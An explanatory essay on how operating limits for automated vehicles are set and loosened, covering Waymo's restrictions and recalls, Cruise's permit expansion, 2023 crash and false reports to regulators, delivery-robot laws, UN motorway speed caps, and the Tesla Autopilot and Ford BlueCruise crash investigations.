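California's rules also create a limit that depends on live data. Local emergency officials can issue "electronic geofencing directives" that require automated vehicles to leave an active emergency zone, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. These officials are responding to the emergency, so they may know about it before any weather service or map supplier. But they have to send the directive while handling the emergency, and cars that arrive before the directive is sent get no warning. Routine roadworks presumably wouldn't qualify as an emergency, so the directives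 would have done little about the closures that led to the freeway ban.

### A limit as a remedy

Waymo and the DMV used these restrictions after a failure, when they knew the hazard. Such a stopgap has to be safer than continuing as before while engineers work on the cause. It may be needed for only a few weeks, and a recall or a permit order means a regulator is already paying attention.

A limit justifies lighter oversight in advance only if it excludes hazards that nobody has yet seen the system mishandle, and continues to exclude them for as long as the oversight stays lighter. Waymo's cars were inside their mapped areas when they drove into floods and closed lanes. A regulator who had relaxed its scrutiny because the cars were confined to those areas would have relied on a limit that excluded neither hazard.

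Lighter oversight could also make such failures harder to find. A car stuck in a flooded street soon attracts attention, but one that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything may leave no trace outside the company's logs. None of the eleven closed-lane events behind the November recall involved a collision, so none would have appeared in crash reports. If companies have to report only crashes, the regulator may not learn that a restriction is failing until a car crashes.

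The restrictions in 2026 also differed in how well they worked. Weather controls had been in force for a month when the Atlanta car drove into the water. Three days after the November update, which was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, three more cars entered closed lanes. By contrast, Waymo's June recall, which NHTSA published in July, lists no incursions during the complete pause on freeway driving that began on 19 May.

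A complete ban on freeways is easier to enforce than a ban on closed lanes, because freeways are fixed on the map, while lane closures change. A ban on closed lanes fits the hazard much more closely and excludes far fewer trips, but it relies on recognising closures, which is the ability that had failed. The freeway ban excludes thousands of safe trips, but it deserves more credit from a regulator deciding whether to lighten oversight, because it doesn't depend on that ability.

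Even a complete freeway ban can move risk elsewhere, because passengers may instead ride on surface streets or in a human-driven car, which also have dangers. That risk is small during a pause of a few weeks, but it matters more if the ban becomes permanent.

### School buses

Some of Waymo's most persistent violations happened on ordinary streets where its cars were allowed to operate. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles for this in December 2025 and said it had completed the software fix on 17 November (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

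The Austin school district counted 19 illegal school bus passings by Waymo vehicles. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that five happened in November and another on 1 December. At least one therefore happened after the fix. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the 14 January incident involved a bus on a special-needs route.

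On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. The fix therefore did not eliminate the school bus violations, but the rate per mile could still have fallen sharply, because Waymo was driving many more miles after the fix and the period after it may have been longer.

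Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Citations are an imperfect measure too, since authorities have to detect a violation and decide to act on it. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes him as adding that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

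A geofence offers little help here, because school buses stop throughout a city, often outside pupils' homes, and excluding every street they use would close much of the service area. Limiting operating hours would help more. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were commonly being picked up or dropped off, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply. Stopping at those hours would have reduced the number of buses the cars encountered while engineers worked on the software. It would also have closed the service for part of every school day, and a car that encountered a bus on a late trip or a field trip would have behaved as before.

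## Limits raised under commercial pressure: Cruise and delivery robots

Permits usually loosen over time, though California tightened Waymo's in 2026. Companies start under narrow limits and then ask for wider ones. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, went from night service on selected streets to round-the-clock service across San Francisco in 14 months, and the state suspended its permits 75 days later.

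### California's staged permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares.

The California DMV issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means commercial service. Cruise reached these stages in 2015, October 2020 and September 2021 (California DMV, 2021). The CPUC has separate programmes for cars with and without a safety driver, each with a pilot stage with free rides and a deployment stage with paid ones. Cruise could charge for rides with a safety driver from February 2022 (CPUC, 2022) and for driverless rides from that June.

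The table compares the first limits on paid driverless rides, in the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), with those in the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023).

| Limit | June 2022 | August 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | All day |
| Area | Selected streets, not the downtown core | All of San Francisco |
| Top speed | 30 mph | 35 mph |
| Fleet | 30 cars | No limit |

The first permit also kept the cars away from active rail crossings and light-rail lanes, and the CPUC did not allow them to carry the public in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow.

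These limits mostly reduced the number of people near the cars. A car that stops in the wrong place at 3 a.m. blocks fewer buses than one that does so at 5 p.m., although night is not the safest time to drive in San Francisco.

In 2022 the CPUC wrote that Cruise's passenger safety plan suited a service that ran overnight and stayed out of downtown. If Cruise wanted to change the hours, area, road types, speed or weather, it had to submit a new plan, which gave the commission a chance to review each expansion. However, the plan covered matters such as how passengers find the right car, contact the company and deal with a hostile stranger, not how well the car drove.

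### The vote of August 2023

Cruise asked for the wider limits in December 2022, about six months after it got its first permit to charge for driverless rides. San Francisco's transport agencies objected. People had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of December, and most of those involved Cruise. The city also described a Cruise car that blocked a fire vehicle on its way to an emergency and another that ran over a fire hose. It asked the CPUC to keep driverless service out of downtown and out of peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps.

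Cruise replied that these objections were about policy and identified no fault in its passenger plan. It said that the DMV was responsible for judging how well the cars drove and that the city could enforce traffic law. It also argued that its small night service had already been the cautious first step.

The commission largely agreed. It found the new plan complete and reasonable, and noted that the DMV had approved the wider operating domain. It also cited Cruise's record of five collisions, none with injuries, under the paid driverless permit. The commission was concerned about the unplanned stops and the incidents at emergency scenes, but it called the city's reports "anecdotes" and said its rules set no performance threshold for expanding.

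This left a weak point in the review. The CPUC relied on the DMV to assess whether the cars drove safely, and the DMV, in issuing deployment permits, relied heavily on the manufacturer's certification that it had tested its cars and was satisfied they were safe.

The commission also applied a stricter standard to the city's statistics than to Cruise's. San Francisco had used four crashes in an estimated 790,000 miles to calculate that Cruise's injury crash rate was much higher than the national average for human drivers. The CPUC rejected this because the mileage was too small, the comparison ignored road type, and other vehicles had hit the Cruise car from behind in three of the four crashes. Those are fair criticisms. The city's figures give a rate of about 5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 13, so the true rate could have been well below or well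 above that of human drivers on the same streets. But Cruise's count of five collisions without injury came with no mileage, so it is no better as evidence of safety.

The commission also wrote that none of the reported incidents had caused bodily harm to passengers or the public. But an appendix to the same resolution describes a June 2022 crash involving a driverless Cruise car, after which occupants of both vehicles were treated for allegedly minor injuries.

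On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved the expansion by 3 votes to 1, and gave Waymo a similar approval the same day. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both companies could already give free driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, and the vote let them charge. Chambers of commerce and technology groups had supported Cruise's request, as had organisations for blind people and others who cannot drive.

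A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. Koopman (2024) recounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the DMV then asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman entered the crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets in downtown San Francisco against the signal. She crossed the lane of a Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to move again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

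The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact of this kind, but for the side impact it tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not recognise this and the car drove on. It stopped only when a mismatch in wheel rotation put the system into a degraded mode. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

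Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting her, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman draws on the same report but stresses that she landed about 21.5 feet ahead of the car, which was then travelling at 18.4 mph, and that braking at that moment would have prevented contact. The deceleration needed to stop in that distance is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{(27.0 \text{ ft/s})^2}{2 \times 21.5 \text{ ft}} \approx 17 \text{ ft/s}^2 \approx 0.53\,g$$

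An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road. At 0.8 *g* the car would have had about 0.27 seconds to react, far too little for a human driver but perhaps enough for a computer. Koopman also points out that the car had sped up while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived.

The car dragged the pedestrian because it tried to pull over, a maneuver meant to bring it to a minimal-risk condition. It was moving at a speed below the cap for almost any low-speed class.

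### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise briefed the DMV, NHTSA and the mayor's office that day without mentioning the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that staff meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Senior staff were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

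The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a different account. It says that the video the DMV saw ended at the first stop, and that the DMV learned of the later movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw. It concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

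The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October on two grounds: the cars were unsafe for public operation, and the company had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the permit for driverless testing. The financial penalties came later:

- Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with NHTSA and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of obligations under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The report had left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct it in a second report ten days after the crash.
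- NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty. Cruise also identified and amended four earlier crash reports that lacked necessary details.
- The CPUC settled for $112,500, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports.

These add up to about $2.1 million, and losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more. Newsday reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives, cut 24% of its staff and cancelled its plans to expand.

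When a regulator widens limits in stages, each stage depends on what the company reports about the last one. A company that wants to expand has a reason to present its incidents favourably, and Cruise was seeking to expand when this crash happened.

### Did the wider limits cause the crash?

San Francisco thought the expansion had gone too far. On the day of the suspension, the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated a call for the CPUC to reverse the expansion.

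The crash happened downtown, 31 minutes before the old 10 p.m. start time. Under the June 2022 rules, either the location or the time would have ruled out a paid driverless Cruise ride. The higher speed limit played no part, since the car never exceeded 19.1 mph before the impact.

Even so, the crash could have happened without the August vote. The car had no passengers, and Cruise could already run driverless cars across the city at any hour if it didn't charge fares. The vote may still have contributed, but the published account of the crash isn't enough to tell. Once Cruise could earn money from daytime and downtown rides, it had more reason to send cars there, and the empty car may have been between paid trips.

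The software fault did not depend on the hour or the district, so a car that misjudged where it had hit someone could have dragged a pedestrian on a quiet street at 3 a.m. The old limits would have made such collisions rarer by keeping cars away from crowded crossings and heavy traffic. But they would not have fixed the fault, and with fewer collisions the company might have taken longer to find it.

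According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. One event can't show whether the injury rate rose after August. Lifting the limits probably increased exposure to an existing fault, but nobody can say by how much.

### Laws for sidewalk robots

The same question applies to delivery robots, which are much smaller. Virginia passed the first state law for them in 2017, and Pennsylvania passed a far more permissive one in 2020. The energy column shows figures for the heaviest empty robot each law allows, moving at its top speed.

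| Law | Maximum weight, empty | Top speed | Kinetic energy (Virginia = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb | 10 mph | 1 |
| Pennsylvania, 2020, pedestrian areas | 550 lb | 12 mph | 16 |
| Pennsylvania, 2020, roads | 550 lb | 25 mph | 69 |

The sidewalk speed limit rose by only a fifth, so comparing speeds alone would miss most of the change. Pennsylvania's limit is also about four times walking pace.

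The companies that wanted to use the robots helped shape these laws. Starship Technologies, which makes small six-wheeled robots, worked with Virginia's legislators on the 2017 bill, and its robots met the 50-pound limit. By 2020 FedEx and Amazon were testing robots too, and they lobbied for state laws to allow them. The comparison suggests that the limits followed the products companies wanted to deploy. It doesn't show a state relaxing its own rule after watching the robots at work, because the laws came from different legislatures.

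State vehicle regulators were more cautious. The *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* (2021) is guidance from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run vehicle licensing in US states and Canadian provinces. One contributor worked for Pennsylvania's transport department. The whitepaper, written six months after Pennsylvania's law, called it "premature" to give guidance on deployment because regulators needed more information from tests and pilots.

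AAMVA recommended that an employee accompany each robot during testing until the company could supervise it safely from a distance. It said robots on sidewalks should go no faster than pedestrians expect. On roads, robots slower than 10 mph should travel facing oncoming traffic, as pedestrians do, and faster ones should follow the rules for bicycles. The association also wanted companies to report injuries and property damage, and suggested letting each local government decide whether to allow robots, how many to allow, and where.

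Some cities had already set their own limits. In December 2017 San Francisco restricted the robots to testing under permit, at up to 3 mph, with no more than nine citywide. Toronto banned them from its sidewalks in 2021.

Limits on weight and speed also don't address one of the main problems, which is robots blocking people's way. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported that a Starship robot waiting at a kerb ramp had kept her from getting off the road, and the University of Pittsburgh paused its trial. The robot was light and stationary, so it was within any limit on weight or speed. A rule about where robots may wait would have addressed the danger more directly.

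Higher limits did not guarantee a successful business either. FedEx and Amazon both ended their robot trials in October 2022, less than two years after Pennsylvania's law took effect, though the law stayed in place.

### From 60 to 130 km/h on motorways

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping by Level 3 systems on motorways. According to the United Nations, it took effect on 22 January 2021 and capped their speed at 60 km/h (37 mph). Under that cap, the systems are useful mainly in traffic jams.

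Germany proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h (81 mph) in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect, so the proposal cannot have been based on any system's safety record under the regulation. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) describes experts from ten other countries and the European Commission as "rather supportive".

The change itself took longer. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June 2022, and *UN Regulation No. 157* gives 4 January 2023 as the date it took effect in the countries that chose to apply it. Rocking Robots, a robotics news site, repeats the official explanation that the amendment built on experience in various countries. That experience may have been useful for checking sensors and handovers, but driving in a traffic jam is weak evidence of how a car performs at 130 km/h. A car at the new cap has 4.7 times the kinetic energy and braking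 distance it has at the old one. In ten seconds it travels 361 metres, compared with 167 at the old cap, which matters if a driver is slow to take over.

The higher speed cap came with further requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) lists provisions on lane changes, minimal-risk manoeuvres, responses to emergency vehicles and data collection. The car must record when the system is active and when it starts a lane change, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. The system may still operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. FEMA, the European motorcyclists' federation, argued in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcyclists' safety had to come first when automated cars change lanes at high speed.

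Raising a limit this way is better than just changing the number. The old cap reduced the harm from each failure, while the new requirements are meant to make failures rarer. They are a reasonable substitute if the tests are demanding enough, though passing a test before launch is a different kind of evidence from a record on the road.

### Evidence or money

A narrow service often can't cover its costs. Thirty cars working eight hours a night provide at most 240 paid car-hours. At an assumed $30 per car-hour, Cruise would have taken in about $2.6 million a year, very little for a company developing its own driving software. In 2021, before it had carried any paying driverless passengers, Cruise told the CPUC that it planned to cover all of San Francisco. The company had therefore set its goal before the evidence existed, although the evidence could still have affected when Cruise reached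 it.

An expansion with a commercial motive can still be safe. Waymo also wanted more customers and received its approval on the same day as Cruise, and its injury crash rate in San Francisco has since been about 90% below that of human drivers. The CPUC's review applied much the same test to both companies and did not distinguish between them.

Regulators could judge whether evidence or revenue is driving an expansion if they kept a record of the following:

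- the performance threshold for the next stage, written down before the company applies, such as a maximum number of unplanned stops per 10,000 miles;
- miles driven and incidents under the old limits, including near misses and blocked emergency vehicles, broken down by hour and district;
- supervised driving under the proposed conditions, with a count of how often the safety driver took over;
- every request that the regulator refused, delayed or reversed, with the reasons.

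If evidence determines when limits rise, companies with poor records should wait longer and some requests should fail, whereas if revenue does, limits will rise on the company's schedule whatever the record shows. Cruise did not have to meet a threshold, Germany proposed the higher motorway cap before there was a record, and Pennsylvania allowed heavy robots while regulators were still asking for more tests. All three cases fit the revenue explanation better, though public benefits such as mobility for disabled people also counted in Cruise's favour.

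Regulators sometimes hold or tighten limits. NHTSA refused to create a 35 mph class of small vehicles, and California took Waymo off its freeways in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas is adding licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. But California and Texas acted only after incidents on the road.

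California now requires more evidence before a company advances to the next level of authorization. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, reports a minimum of 50,000 test miles for each level of driverless authorization, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above about 60 crashes per million miles, at 95% confidence, which is roughly seven times the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates. For a truck with 500,000 crash-free miles, the upper bound would be about 6 crashes per million miles.

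The mileage requirement therefore guards against very bad systems, but most of the evidence that a system is safe has to come from elsewhere. The new rules also require a safety case, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), but they leave the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies unchanged.

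## Driver assistance used outside its stated domain: Tesla and Ford

The owner of a private car decides where to use its driver assistance, while for a robotaxi the company makes that decision. The manufacturer of a private car can name suitable roads in the manual, as Tesla did for Autopilot. It can also program the system not to work on other roads, as Ford did for the hands-free mode of BlueCruise. Autopilot and BlueCruise are both Level 2 systems, so the driver must supervise them at all times.

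### Autopilot's limit in the manual

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's manuals said Autosteer was for fully attentive drivers on limited-access highways, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. But drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the cameras could detect lane markings, including roads with junctions and driveways.

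In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The highway was not limited-access, so it had crossing traffic. After investigating, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied with their plans. Tesla sent no formal reply for years, though it told NTSB staff that limits on operating domain did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

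Tesla's argument has some basis, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to handle whatever the software cannot. But Tesla had already decided which roads suited Autosteer when it wrote the manual, and it left the driver to enforce that decision.

### What NHTSA found in the crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear.

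The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the 211 crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those.

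Five seconds is usually enough. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 0.7 *g*, a car at 70 mph stops in about 390 feet. In five seconds at that speed it travels 513 feet. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

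These percentages show that many of the crashes were avoidable and that the car's checks on the driver had not prevented them. They don't measure how often Autopilot users stop paying attention, because drivers who were watching mostly avoided the hazard and their trips never entered the sample.

NHTSA doesn't separate its published crash counts by type of road either, so they don't show what share of crashes happened outside the domain in the manual. Two of the crashes it describes clearly did. In March 2023, a Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. In July, another fatally crashed into a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia.

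Other crashes happened on the kind of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot. At about 4 a.m. one day in February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck at about 70 mph on Interstate 680 in California, according to *Tesla Settles Suit over Fatal 2023 Autopilot Crash, Avoiding a Jury Trial* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site ITHome. The truck was parked across a lane while its crew dealt with an earlier crash. The Tesla's driver died and his brother was seriously injured. Interstate 680 is a limited-access highway, so confining Autopilot to such roads would not have prevented this crash.

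Road conditions mattered as well as road type. NHTSA counted 145 crashes in which a Tesla lost grip with Autosteer on, for instance on a wet road. A map of suitable highways would not have excluded those conditions, just as Waymo's maps did not exclude floods.

### The recall and the doubts about it

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few restrictions on use. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with any version of Autopilot, about 2 million vehicles according to CBT News.

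The remedy was new software that added checks on the driver when Autosteer was switched on, when the car was outside controlled-access highways and when it approached traffic controls, according to the recall text quoted by Teslarati, an electric-car news site. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose Autosteer. But the remedy did not confine Autosteer to the roads specified in the manual. The software has to detect when the car is outside controlled-access highways to apply the extra checks there, so Tesla could probably have blocked Autosteer there instead.

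In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked, because it was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the new software and about the results of its own preliminary tests. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Because drivers could switch that part off, it was hardly a stronger safeguard than an instruction in the manual.

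### How Ford enforces its map

BlueCruise also combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Its hands-free mode works only on what Ford calls Blue Zones, limited-access highways that a supplier has mapped in detail and that meet requirements for lane width and curvature. The car uses GPS to check whether it is in a Blue Zone. CBT News reports that the system covers 97% of the US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals.

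The map limits only BlueCruise's hands-free mode. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), BlueCruise has a second mode in which the driver's hands must stay on the wheel. That mode has no restriction on road type and works at up to 113 mph, compared with 80 mph for hands-free driving. It is the BlueCruise mode closest to Autopilot, which also expected the driver to hold the wheel. A Ford owner could have used it on many of the same rural roads where Tesla drivers used Autopilot.

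Ford's map therefore keeps hands-free driving off roads with crossing traffic, but drivers can still use automation there with their hands on the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel is a safeguard because the driver can take over sooner and the car can detect when nobody is holding the wheel.

The speed limit for hands-free driving matches the system's abilities less well. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when travelling at high speed. The NTSB says this applies above 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph. Ford's reason is that the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden, unnecessary braking could also cause a crash.

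Between about 65 and 80 mph, a driver could use BlueCruise hands-free while its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles. Automatic emergency braking was still available, but it activated only at the highest level of confidence that the obstacle was real, and drivers could turn it off without losing BlueCruise. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but did not say that it ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

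### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Within nine days in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at over 70 mph. Both were in Blue Zones and had the latest available map data.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| Road | Interstate 10, straight | Interstate 95, on a curve in a work zone |
| Lighting | Street lighting across all lanes | Little direct light at the crash site |
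| Speed | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | 1,300 feet | 524 feet |
| Driver's attention | Mostly on the navigation screen | Probably on a phone |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, the Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, though the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The Mach-E's driver had about 12 seconds to see the Honda. A driver some way ahead had already changed lanes to avoid it.

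The Ford had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes, and the system warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for a total of at most one second, in short glances, and the system gave no further warning. It sounded an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. Under that rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds, or about 530 feet of travel at 75 mph, and never get an alert.

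The camera failed differently in Philadelphia. It classified the driver as attentive, with high confidence, because her eyes pointed at the windshield. A still image from the camera shows her holding what looks like a phone just above the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the state's legal limit. The crash killed the drivers of the two cars stopped ahead of her. One car had broken down, and the other driver was helping.

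She may have had less time to react than the 524-foot view suggests, because another car swerved out of her lane shortly before the crash and may have hidden the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was 209 feet from them. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car at 72 mph needs about 410 feet to stop, but at the 45 mph speed limit it needs about 196, so an attentive driver obeying the limit could just have stopped in time.

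Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows the posted speed limit, but BlueCruise doesn't require drivers to use it, and they can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The car's map still listed the limit from before the work zone, 55 mph, so the system would have allowed 75 mph if it had relied on the map. Even if the camera had read the 45 mph signs correctly, the driver could have set the system to 65 mph. Hands-free driving also remained available in the work zone because the narrowed lanes still met Ford's requirements.

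The Ford's sensors identified the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest level of confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems using radar and cameras to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at such speeds at night. Those conditions are ordinary for night-time driving on the highways where Ford had approved hands-free use.

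### What the map leaves out

Ford's map keeps hands-free driving on highways, away from crossing traffic, but a car there can still hit a stopped vehicle, and at high speed. The map can therefore reduce the variety of hazards while making collisions with the remaining ones more severe. It lowers the share of miles driven outside the permitted domain but does not reduce the risk inside it.

BlueCruise relied on the driver to handle that remaining risk. An attentive driver is as much an operating condition of any Level 2 system as a suitable road. Ford enforced the road limit with a map and tried to enforce attention with a camera, but in these two crashes the camera system classified one driver's brief glances and another's phone use as watching the road.

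Crash counts can't show whether Ford's map made its system safer than Tesla's. NHTSA's analysis found 13 fatal frontal crashes among about 2 million Teslas, or 6.5 per million vehicles. Ford's two fatal crashes among 129,222 BlueCruise-equipped Mach-Es come to about 15 per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 56. The two counts also cover different periods, and a proper comparison would need the miles driven with each system engaged.

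Neither company knows about all the crashes involving its cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from NTSB investigators. Tesla receives data automatically from its cars, but mostly when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbag deployment. A regulator who relied on the companies to report signs that a limit was failing would have missed many of them.

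NHTSA opened its BlueCruise investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025, a step that normally comes before a recall. It had found two more frontal collisions involving BlueCruise-equipped Mach-Es and concluded that the system's trouble detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes. In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) asked Ford for more data.

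The NTSB's recommendations of March 2026 mostly concern what happens inside the map. It wants Ford to:

- make the driver monitor add up repeated short distractions, and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone;
- keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use;
- reduce how far drivers can set the speed above the limit.

The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can do. A cap of 60 mph on hands-free driving would have kept BlueCruise below the speed at which its cruise control ignores stationary cars. But the cap could also leave a slow car in 75 mph traffic, the same problem that low-speed vehicles have on city streets. Better braking would avoid that trade-off, and the NTSB notes that a recent federal standard covers stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night.

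### Foreseeable misuse

Both manufacturers say the driver remains responsible. According to Ford's manual, BlueCruise "does not relieve you of your responsibility to drive with due care". After the NTSB's findings, Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, CBT News reports. Prosecutors had charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

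In some crashes, the driver is clearly to blame. A Tesla with Autopilot on crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A drunk driver doing 72 mph through a work zone might have crashed even without BlueCruise.

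The regulators accept that drivers were at fault, but they also say that a manufacturer can predict some kinds of misuse and should design for them. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both BlueCruise crashes. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it wrote that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role.

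Two findings support the regulators. Drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, so those criteria allowed unsafe behaviour. And many Ford owners apparently did not know about the limitation they were supposed to compensate for. Among the 2,004 non-crash reports it collected on Ford's systems, NHTSA found a trend of complaints that cruise control had failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles, often to the driver's surprise. Holding drivers responsible for supervising a system is more reasonable if they have been told where it fails.

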